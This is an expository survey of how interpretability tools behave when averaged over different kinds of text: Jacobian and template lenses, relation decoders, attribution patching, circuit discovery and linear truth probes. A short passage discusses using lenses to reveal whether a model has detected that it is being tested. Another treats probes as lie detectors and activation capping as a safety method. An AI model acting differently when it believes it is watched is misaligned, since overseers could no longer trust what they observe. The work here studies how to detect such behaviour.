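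*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combines the logit lens with *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. When the target language was Norwegian Nynorsk, the total probability of English function words such as "the" rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the total probability of Cyrillic characters stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 24. Patching gave mostly the same timing. Both methods suggest that this model starts from a default of English and other widely used languages in Latin script and turns to the target language later.

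Some models default to English more strongly than others. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, found that Qwen-3 shifts towards English tokens in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking do. The study used the logit lens and describes its evidence as suggestive, not causal.

There is also some evidence against an English stage. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini answered questions more accurately in the original language than in English translation, as did Llama and Mistral in most cases. It calls the models "locally monolingual", meaning they also rely on the input language internally. Accuracy alone is weak evidence for this, because a translation can lose details the answer depends on, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show which layers are responsible.

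Together, these studies make a good case that the middle layers of several models lean towards English. They don't show that those layers contain English sentences or words, and the language of a fitted lens's top words shouldn't count as separate evidence for the lean.

### Other explanations that change with the data

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described a similar problem in 2021, before the Jacobian lens, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they have in common. The researchers did this for BERT, an early language model, with several collections of text. A neuron often seemed to represent one simple concept in one collection and an unrelated concept in another. The same happened with combinations of neurons. This is partly because each collection covers only a narrow range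 of possible sentences, so its top examples resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with the neuron.

That study showed an error with the same structure, though it didn't average slopes. The description of the neuron changed with the text, even though the model and neuron stayed the same. Anyone who had looked at only one collection of text would have had no reason to doubt the description.

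A lens also resembles a simplified model, since it replaces all the later layers with one matrix. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing computer code, then simplified the models' internal representations by clustering them or keeping only a few directions. The simplified versions closely matched the originals on data like the training data, but matched them less well on new kinds of data, such as brackets nested more deeply than in training. Sometimes the original handled the new data and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better. A close match on familiar data therefore doesn't show whether a simplified model will do better or worse than the original on other data.

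In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the direction that separates normal assistant behaviour from role-playing in Qwen3-32B, separately for each of 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. As with the lenses, repeated fits suggest that noise alone is unlikely to explain these differences. Two independent English fits had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili fits had a similarity of 0.886.

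How much harm the mismatch does depends on how the direction is used. When Yoo and colleagues pushed activations away from the assistant direction, using each language's own direction instead of the English one made the model give harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often. But a safety method called *activation capping* also needs a threshold. When the threshold was calibrated on English, the model's normal state was above it in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so the method would have altered ordinary behaviour in those languages.

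### One lens for many models and languages

Researchers often fit one lens and use it widely, partly because fitting is slow. He and colleagues needed about 11 hours on one graphics processor to fit a lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts. At that rate, the original recipe of 1,000 texts would take roughly 110 hours.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fitted its lens to the original Qwen3-8B using only 24 general-purpose texts of step-by-step reasoning, then used that lens to read every model it compared. To measure whether a model treats a statement as false, the study counted words such as "untrue" and "mistaken" among the lens's top ten. Its list has 15 English and 35 Chinese words because the readouts mix the two languages. Counting both is a sensible precaution, since the count stays the same if a different fitting corpus replaces "false" with its Chinese equivalent.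 It wouldn't help if the different corpus changed the concept as well as the word.

Using the original model's lens throughout ensures that any change in the readout comes from the activations. If each model had its own lens, the change could also come from the lens. However, the other models' later layers may process an activation differently, and the original model's lens doesn't capture that difference.

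Yoo and colleagues interpreted their directions from 31 languages by approximating each one with a few Jacobian lens vectors. The first vector chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" for 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" for four more. This suggests that the directions share some content, although their geometry differs. But English labels for the Swahili direction don't show that the model stores its Swahili persona in English, for the same reason as with "London". Refitting the lens on Swahili text would show how much of the agreement comes from the directions and how much from the lens.

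All the direct evidence that a lens depends on its fitting corpus concerns languages. Nobody appears to have published a matched comparison of lenses fitted on computer code, mathematics, legal text or chat. Ostrow and colleagues measured the coherence of their lens directions on held-out text, which doesn't show what a lens fitted on that text would display. The lens fitted on reasoning texts had no counterpart fitted on other text. A similar effect is plausible wherever the same activation leads to different words in different kinds of text, but its size is unknown.

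Until someone measures how much the fitting corpus changes the readout, recording the corpus would at least let others repeat a reading. Saini and colleagues recommend saving each lens with a list of its fitting data and the random seed. For safety research, where a lens might help reveal whether a model has detected that it is being tested, He and colleagues propose an experiment. They would keep the language and task fixed, vary how often the fitting texts discuss oversight, and compare the readings of identical activations. If the readings changed, an apparent sign that the model has detected a test could partly reflect the texts used to fit the lens.

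## Averages within one relation, task or circuit

A model uses the same activation in many ways across a collection of web pages. If this variety spoils an average, averaging should work better over inputs that all make the model do the same thing. Researchers have tried this with single types of fact, such as the capitals of countries, and with single tasks, such as working out who received a drink.

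### Decoding one relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, split each fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", these are Miles Davis, "plays the instrument" and the trumpet. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to turn its activation for the subject, s, into a final vector, F(s), that predicts "trumpet". The function F runs through many layers, but the researchers asked whether one linear map per relation could replace it.

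1. Choose eight examples of the relation.
2. Give the model each example after the other seven, so that it knows what kind of answer to produce. Record F(sᵢ) and its Jacobian Jᵢ at the subject's activation in an earlier layer.
3. Average the eight Jacobians to get a matrix W, and average F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ to get a constant vector b.
4. For a new subject, compute βWs + b, unembed it and take the top word.

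If β is 1, the decoder is the average of eight straight-line approximations, F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ). W underestimates how far the output moves, partly because the model rescales its vectors, so Hernandez and colleagues set β above 1. Unlike the J-lens, the decoder has a constant term and uses prompts about only one relation.

They built a dataset of 47 relations with over 10,000 facts and tested mainly GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. A decoder is *faithful* on a subject if its top word matches the model's. For 48% of the relations, the decoders were faithful on a majority of subjects. The decoders also did better than the logit lens and than a linear regression fitted to eight examples. The advantage over regression makes sense because each example gives a regression only one input and one output, while a Jacobian describes how the output responds to a small change in any direction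 of the input.

A linear approximation can fail even when the inputs all come from one relation. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced its answers for more than 6% of them. Trying other layers and other sets of examples didn't help, so a bad sample is an unlikely cause. The linear methods did worst mostly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer.

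To test whether the model uses what the decoders describe, the researchers ran the decoders backwards. For example, they calculated what change to the activation for Miles Davis should turn the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", then made that change and checked the answer. For almost every relation, these edits succeeded more often than the decoder's predictions matched the model's.

A decoder can also be used as a lens for one attribute. When a prompt stated a falsehood repeatedly, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J almost always repeated it and gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The decoder, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of 11,891 such prompts.

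### The averaged Jacobian and the constant

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) later tested the decoder without its constant, keeping only the averaged Jacobian. In GPT-J and Llama-7b, this worked nearly as well as the full decoder for relations between forms of a word (morphology).

For facts, the constant seems to matter more. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) combined the constant from one relation with the averaged Jacobian from a related one, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and 24 athletes. The table gives the number of correct answers.

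| Relation that supplies the constant | With its own Jacobian | With the related relation's Jacobian | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 of 22 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 19 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 6 |

The averaged Jacobian for "largest city" was as good at finding capitals as the one for "capital". Apparently these Jacobians mostly extract information about the subject, and the constant selects the kind of answer. The test covers only two pairs of similar relations, though, and Jacobians from less similar relations might not be interchangeable.

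Rohweder and colleagues then averaged Jacobians over prompts that specify no relation, such as "France is known for", and checked how highly the resulting *entity lens* ranked the model's answers to specific questions. In OLMo-3-7B, these ranks predicted which of 28 relations had faithful decoders, with a rank correlation of 0.74. They suggest that decoding works when the subject readily evokes the answer, as a country evokes its capital, whereas a person's name rarely evokes their father. The evidence is correlational, and in Qwen3-8B the plain logit lens predicted faithfulness better than the entity lens (0.79 against 0.66).

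They also tested how much the choice of examples matters. One version of the entity lens subtracts the activations of eight reference people from the subject's activation before applying the Jacobians. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of the word "French" was 47 when the reference people were not French and 665 when they were. Without the subtraction, the ranks were 64 and 55. So it mattered little whose Jacobians were averaged, but subtracting the activations of similar people removed what they had in common with the subject.

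The faithfulness scores also need some caution. The decoder for capitals matched OLMo-3-7B on 87.5% of countries, and the decoder for fathers matched it on 7.5% of people. But there were only 24 countries, including the eight in the prompt and the eight used to compute the Jacobians. Scoring only the first token also makes some relations too easy. When asked where someone studied, the model began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a decoder that always gave this word would be 59% faithful.

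Results also vary with the wording of the question. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) replaces the averaged Jacobian with a linear probe trained to match the model's output probabilities, partly because Jacobians take a lot of computation and add their own variability. According to Rohweder and colleagues, that work found that how linear a relation is depends on the model, the layer and the phrasing.

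### Attribution patching

A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of a model's performance on one task. A standard example of such a task is completing "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with "Jessica". Researchers look for the important components with activation patching. In this example, they replace one component's activation with its activation from a second prompt that has a different answer, then measure how the score of "Jessica" changes.

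This gives the exact effect but needs a new run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in the model Chinchilla 70B. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once with a gradient:

estimated effect = (activation in second prompt − activation in first prompt) · gradient of the score at the first prompt

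Two forward passes provide the activations and one backward pass provides the gradients for every component.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from one activation to the other. It can miss an attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token, because a small change barely alters the attention while a large change can redirect it. Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after it. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a test on GPT-2, so measuring a few effects exactly could correct much of the error.

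### Adding up scores over prompts and positions

To find a circuit for a task, researchers combine the scores from many prompts. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values, and they use a *cancellation ratio* to measure how much would cancel in a signed average:

1 − |sum of the effects| / sum of the absolute effects

This is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For the earlier product with a 90/10 mix, it is 0.2.

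They calculated the ratio for 120 versions of the drink prompt, made from one template and six names, and reported that effects often cancelled out. So changing only the names in a prompt can reverse a component's effect. They did not measure how many important components a signed average would have missed.

The same problem arises within a single prompt, because a component acts at every token position. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) gives each connection between components one score, ranks the connections by the absolute value of that score, and keeps the top k. Which connections it keeps depends on how the score combines the effects at different positions. Suppose three connections have the following effects at four positions.

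| Connection | Effects by position | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, −9, 0, 0 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the circuit is limited to two connections, the signed sum selects B and C, the sum of absolute values selects A and B, and the largest absolute value selects A and C.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small on the drink task in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). Summing over positions before taking absolute values, instead of after, changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while using a different sample of prompts changed only 3.9%. Replacing the sum of absolute values with the largest absolute value changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples. A sum tends to favour connections like B, which have small effects in many places,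 over connections like C, which have a large effect in one place.

The proposed remedy is to score each connection separately at each position, including the connections through which attention moves information between positions. In one task, the model must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a plausible end date. On this task, the position-aware circuits matched the model's behaviour about as well as ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude more connections.

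Real prompts differ in length, so the fifth token of one may not correspond to the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and combine scores within each span. A language model can write these labels, but the choice of spans affects the resulting circuits. In one version, the model put all four digits of the start year in one span. The resulting small circuits were less faithful than those from a person's labels, which separated the first two digits from the last two.

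Effects can still cancel when positions are separated. The score for a span is a signed sum over its tokens, and the average over prompts keeps that sign, so an effect that is positive on some prompts and negative on others can disappear.

### Cancellation between paths in one prompt

A component can affect the output directly, by writing to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to what it wrote. Suppose the direct effect in one prompt is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total effect is +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is +0.1, a tenth of the true value.

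A 10% error in one path has become a 90% error in the total because the paths really do nearly cancel. The estimate is already wrong for the single prompt, before any averaging over inputs, so taking absolute values over prompts can't fix it.

AtP\* deals with this by blocking the gradient through one later layer at a time, recomputing the estimate, and averaging the absolute values of the results. If one layer carries the −9.9, blocking it leaves +10, so the component gets a high score. In Pythia-12B, this recovered several important neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is a sign of heavy cancellation between paths.

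Using many prompts reduces this problem. Kramár and colleagues found that the near-cancellation depends on the pair of prompts, so a component missed in one pair usually shows up in others. Averaging absolute scores over inputs can therefore reduce errors from cancellation within an input, but averaging signed scores can add cancellation between inputs.

### Different circuits for the same computation

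Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different groups of inputs can produce different circuits even when the model handles them in the same way. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. They divided the tokens into four bands by how common they are in the training data, and added a control group that mixed them. In each of five Pythia models, they searched for a circuit three times per group, which gave 75 circuits. The search removed connections according to their exact patching effects, so errors in gradients did not affect the circuits.

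The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared in only one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band found different connections. A model often has several routes for the same information, and small differences in the data can decide which route the search keeps.

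The test could detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those six the search found circuits that differed in both function and structure. To establish that two domains differ, researchers should therefore test each domain's circuit on the other domain as well as compare the two lists of connections.

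### Global weights between features

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits from *features*, learned units that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. For a single prompt, the method shows how much each active feature contributes to others. The researchers also wanted *global weights* that describe how two features interact in general.

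One candidate for the weight between two features can be computed without averaging. Each feature writes a fixed vector to the residual stream and reads from it with another fixed vector. The raw weight V is the dot product of the source's writing vector and the target's reading vector. A source with activation a directly contributes V·a to the target's input. V leaves out effects that pass through attention, which depend on the prompt.

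Raw weights between features include *interference*. Millions of features share a residual stream with only thousands of dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Nearly every pair of features therefore has some weight between them, even if the two never activate on the same text. Such a weight can be large without affecting the model's behaviour.

To filter out these pairs, the researchers multiply V by a statistic from real text. *Expected residual attribution* is the source's average contribution over all tokens, counting it as zero wherever the target is inactive:

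ERA = V × E[a(source) · 1(target active)]

where 1(target active) is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. The target-weighted form, TWERA, gives more influence to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

TWERA = V × E[a(target) · a(source)] / E[a(target)]

Suppose a target is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, always with activation 1. Source A is responsible for 99 of these and source B for the remaining one, each with activation 2. Source C is never active when the target is.

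| Source | Raw weight | Tokens shared with the target | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 99 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw weights rank C first, although it has no effect on this text. Both averages correct this, but they also make B look 99 times less important than A, even though B alone is responsible for the target in its own context. If the sample had missed that one token, B would have scored zero and looked like interference. A connection that matters only in a rare language or an unusual kind of request could disappear from the average in the same way.

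Target weighting helps if the rare context activates the target strongly. If B had activation 20 on its token and raised the target's activation to 10, its TWERA would be 0.92, about the same as A's 0.91, but its ERA would still be a tenth of A's.

Feature activations are never negative, so both averages have the same sign as V, and opposite effects can't cancel as they do in an averaged Jacobian. But both averages can be zero even when a negative weight has a strong effect, because a source that always switches its target off completely is never active at the same time as the target.

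### From activations to parameters

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, use averaged Jacobians to describe a model's parameters. A module inside a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, and each column w of that matrix is the vector the module adds to its output when the corresponding input is 1. To find which words a column promotes or suppresses, they average the Jacobian from the module's output to the final vector over a fixed set of prompts, and then compute

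readout = unembedding × averaged Jacobian × w

The paper calls this readout the parameter's "footprint" and distinguishes it from the parameter's contribution on a particular prompt x, which is f(x)·r(x). Here f(x) is the column's input on that prompt, and r(x) is the response calculated from the prompt's own Jacobian. If f(x) is negative, the column suppresses the words it would otherwise promote.

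Even the average contribution can't be worked out from the footprint. It equals

E[f·r] = E[f]·E[r] + Cov(f, r)

and the footprint supplies only E[r]. For example, if f and r are both +1 in half the prompts and both −1 in the other half, the footprint for that word is zero, but the column raises the word's score by 1 in every prompt.

Cui and colleagues compared predicted responses to small changes with the actual effects in 720 cases from nine models. The predictions had the right sign for 98.0% of word scores, but only 41% of the words predicted to be among the 32 most promoted or 32 most suppressed actually were. Both figures were lower in early layers. The researchers present this as a test of the single-prompt formula, so it supports using Jacobians for small changes more than it supports averaging them.

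They also edited parameters to remove a concept from the model's answers or replace it with another. Across 21 models and all the settings they tried, the edits had the intended effect on an average of 31% of the answers they could score, compared with 3% for random edits of the same size, so the method does find parameters that matter for a concept. But they chose which columns to edit partly from the columns' activations on sample prompts, so the footprints alone might have worked less well.

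## Linear probes trained on pooled domains

Training a linear probe on several domains at once, for instance to tell true statements from false ones, also produces an average, but of activations instead of slopes, and it can mislead in different ways.

### Reading a property and changing it

The simplest probe direction runs from the mean activation of the negative examples, μ⁻, to the mean activation of the positive examples, μ⁺:

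θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

To classify a new activation h, the probe compares θ·h with a threshold. *Linear discriminant analysis* also corrects for other features that vary among examples with the same label:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. Most probes use logistic regression, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that it finds this direction under idealised conditions.

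Suppose activations have two coordinates, and true and false statements have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A statement's length also moves its activation along (1, 1), with variance 9, and each coordinate has noise of variance 1. The difference of means points along (1, 0) and classifies 62% of statements correctly. The discriminant direction is proportional to (10, −9), which nearly cancels the effect of length, and classifies 77% correctly. It is better for reading truth from an activation, but moving an activation along it also changes the second coordinate, which truth doesn't affect.

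Neither formula includes the network's output, so a probe can find a direction that predicts the label but doesn't affect the output. For example, if later layers used only the second coordinate, the output's gradient would point along (0, 1), and moving an activation along (1, 0) would not change the output.

Marks and Tegmark measured both for simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They trained probes on the activations of LLaMA-2 models. They then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, to see whether the model would call them true, and subtracted it from the activations of true statements, to test the reverse. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about statements that really have the opposite truth value. The results are for the 13B model.

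| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its direction affects the model's output. Logistic regression and the difference of means classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of means had a much larger effect on the model's answers. In the 70B model the gap was small, and logistic regression sometimes did better. The direction in the last row comes from text that is neither true nor false and ends in a word to which the model gives either a high or a low probability. Probes trained on this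 text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, but the direction still changed the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it did so because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be likely ones.

### Pooling domains

Pooling can hide a domain in which a probe barely works. Suppose true and false statements have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in domain A, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in domain B, so the directions separating true from false in the two domains are at right angles. Each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of ½, and half the statements in each domain are true.

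| Probe | Direction | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A only | (1, 0) | 98% | 50% |
| 50/50 mix, either formula | (1, 1) | 92% | 92% |
| 90/10 mix, difference of means | (9, 1) | 98% | 59% |
| 90/10 mix, discriminant | (2.7, 1) | 97% | 75% |

With an even mix, the probe points halfway between the two class directions and works fairly well in both domains, though each domain has a better probe of its own. With nine times as many statements from A, the difference of means does little better than guessing in B, but its overall accuracy is still 94%. The discriminant does better in B because its covariance correction favours directions along which the two domains' true statements have similar scores. If the class directions were exact opposites, they would cancel in an even mix, as in the earlier product example.

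Pooling can also make the probe detect the domain instead of the property. Suppose A and B are the same size, and 90% of the statements in A are true but only 10% of those in B. The first coordinate is +½ for true statements and −½ for false ones. The second is +1 for every statement in A and −1 for every statement in B. Among true statements, the second coordinate averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and among false ones it averages −0.8. The difference of means is therefore (1, 1.6), which gives more weight to the domain than to truth.

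With the same noise as before, this probe is 90% accurate overall, but it labels 88% of A's false statements as true. The discriminant mislabels 60% of them. This mistake is reasonable if the aim is to guess as many labels as possible from the same mix, because a statement from A is probably true, but it is a serious fault in a lie detector. If every domain has the same share of true statements, both classes have the same average on the second coordinate, so that coordinate drops out of the difference of means.

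### The template lens

Anthropic's *template lens* connects probes with averaged gradients. It is the variant of the Jacobian lens that can represent words longer than one token. The appendix of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how to get a vector for any word on a list of about 12,700.

1. Ask Claude to write short passages that lead up to w and stop just before it, on varied topics and in varied styles.
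2. Run the model on the passages and average its activations at the final position. Call the result μ_w.
3. Subtract the mean μ over the other words' passages and multiply by the inverse covariance:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

The term λI adds a small constant to every variance, which makes the inverse more stable. Apart from this term, this is the discriminant direction for separating contexts that lead to w from those that don't.

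It can also approximate an average gradient. Let g(h) be the probability that the next word is w, given the activation h. If the activations are Gaussian, the average gradient of g is Σ⁻¹ times the average of g(h)(h − μ), by Stein's result. This second average equals the overall frequency of w times (μ_w − μ), so the average gradient points along t_w, apart from the effect of λ. The Anthropic researchers note that real activations aren't Gaussian and that the next word also depends on the rest of the context. Their argument uses gradients of probabilities, whereas the Jacobian lens starts from the final activations.

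Despite these differences, the two lenses perform similarly on concepts that are single tokens. The template lens was slightly worse at naming the hidden concept in 126 two-step questions, and modestly better at changing the answer when the researchers swapped concepts in 112 pairs. On the earlier set of 50 prompts, it was better at naming the concept and worse at changing the answer. The Jacobian lens got much worse on longer words, but the template lens did not. When the researchers swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model's answer changed from "Russian" to "German".

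The lenses differ most in early layers, where the template lens sometimes shows the final answer before the intermediate steps. This is probably because the template lens, like the tuned lens, is fit to predict the model's output. An early activation may contain information that later layers will use to compute the answer. A predictor makes full use of that information, but a Jacobian reflects it only if strengthening it would, on average, make the model more likely to output the answer.

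The template lens is also unreliable in the final layer. When the model's next word was on the list, it appeared among the lens's top ten only 67% of the time. A few irrelevant words also kept appearing near the top, and the researchers removed them from the list. Varying the topics and styles of the passages is a sensible precaution, because if every passage leading up to "photosynthesis" came from a textbook, the template would partly be a direction for textbooks.

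### A shared direction for truth

Researchers disagree about whether language models have one direction for truth or a different one for each kind of statement. Marks and Tegmark found strong evidence for a shared direction. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words. But in their plots, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities did not always match the direction for the negated statements. Depending on the layer, the two directions were opposite, at right angles, or the same.

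Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They model an activation as

h ≈ topic mean + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G has the same meaning in both kinds of statement, while the effect of t_P reverses when the statement contains "not". A probe trained on affirmative statements finds t_G + t_P, and one trained on negated statements finds t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is

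(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The two probes therefore point in broadly opposite directions when t_P is longer, at right angles when the lengths are equal, and in similar directions when t_G is longer. Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression from early to late layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

Pooling helps here because, with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels and the pooled direction is t_G. With a 90/10 mix, the pooled direction would be t_G + 0.8·t_P, which could still fail on negated statements.

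Bürger and colleagues tested the model on layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, with six topics such as chemical symbols and inventors' home countries. They trained on five topics at a time and tested on the sixth. Their classifier uses t_G and a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements.

| Test | Their classifier | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen topic | 94% | 94.5% |
| Unseen "and" and "or" statements | 75% | 70% |
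| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% |

The role-play result is impressive but comes from only 104 replies across 26 scenarios. Separating t_G from t_P did not help on unseen topics, where logistic regression had already found a good direction from balanced training data. After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. So the model also has features that track truth within one topic, and a probe trained on that topic alone can use them.

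### Different directions for different tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct on seven tasks, including general knowledge, biology and school mathematics. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

In Qwen's last layer, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The directions for TriviaQA and NQ, two sets of general-knowledge questions, had a similarity above 0.7, and their probes transferred well to each other. Probes for biology and mathematics transferred poorly. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found even less overlap between directions for correct answers in science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.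 Across five models, no pair had a similarity above 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

However, "orthogonal" is too strong for Azizian and colleagues' results. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's activations, usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore a considerable overlap, though not enough for reliable transfer. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks mostly used different coordinates. This is weak evidence that the probes use different information, because training a sparse probe tends to keep only one of several correlated coordinates, and small differences in the data can change which one.

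Plain cosine similarity may also be the wrong measure. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare two probes a and b by

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a plain cosine of −0.8. If the first coordinate has variance 100 and the second has variance 1, their scores have a correlation of 0.83, so the probes mostly agree. In Llama-3.3-70B, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The 98% is less surprising than it looks. Each domain's own probe was nearly perfect, so any probe with similar scores had to do well too.

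### Layers, prompts and regularisation

The two sides of the dispute measured slightly different things. Marks and Tegmark, like Bürger and colleagues, mostly used statements the model had not written, while Azizian and colleagues asked whether the model's own answer was right. A model may give a wrong answer that it cannot recognise as wrong. A probe for correctness might then rely on signs of difficulty or confidence, which could well differ between trivia and algebra.

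In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested how much the layer, prompt and task difficulty matter. They used only given statements and trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured transfer by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and near 0 for a consistently backwards probe.

The layer explains why the probes have trouble with negation. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but at layers 4–10 their AUC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G only about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues chose, each explained about 33%, and after that t_G explained more than t_P. The two-dimensional picture thus describes a stage in the model's processing and doesn't hold equally at every layer.

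Probe directions also depend on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before each factual statement made the directions almost orthogonal to those for the bare statements. Directions for differently worded instructions were similar to each other. The instructions also improved some transfer. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts without them, but reached an AUC of 0.96 with them.

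Neither factor was enough to make probes work well on harder tasks. One task asked whether exactly two of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on this task reached an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. The longer lists also make the sentences longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the gap.

Regularisation, the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small, is a less likely explanation for the conflict. Azizian and colleagues chose its strength by cross-validation, and the two kinds of penalty they tried gave similar accuracy on each task. They also found similar failures at two depths, at two token positions and in all three models. Their deeper layers are well past the stage where t_P dominates, so the problem with negation can't explain their results. The kind of task and the meaning of the label seem to matter more.

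### Training on more domains

If every domain had a completely separate direction, adding more domains wouldn't help with a new one. If the directions share a part, pooling strengthens that part relative to the rest. Suppose that any two domains' directions have a cosine of 0.3 because of one shared component. The average of k such directions has a cosine with a new domain's direction of

0.3 / √(0.3 + 0.7/k)

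This is 0.30 for one domain, 0.46 for six and 0.53 for forty, and it cannot exceed 0.55. Adding domains helps at first, but it cannot recover the part of the direction unique to the new domain.

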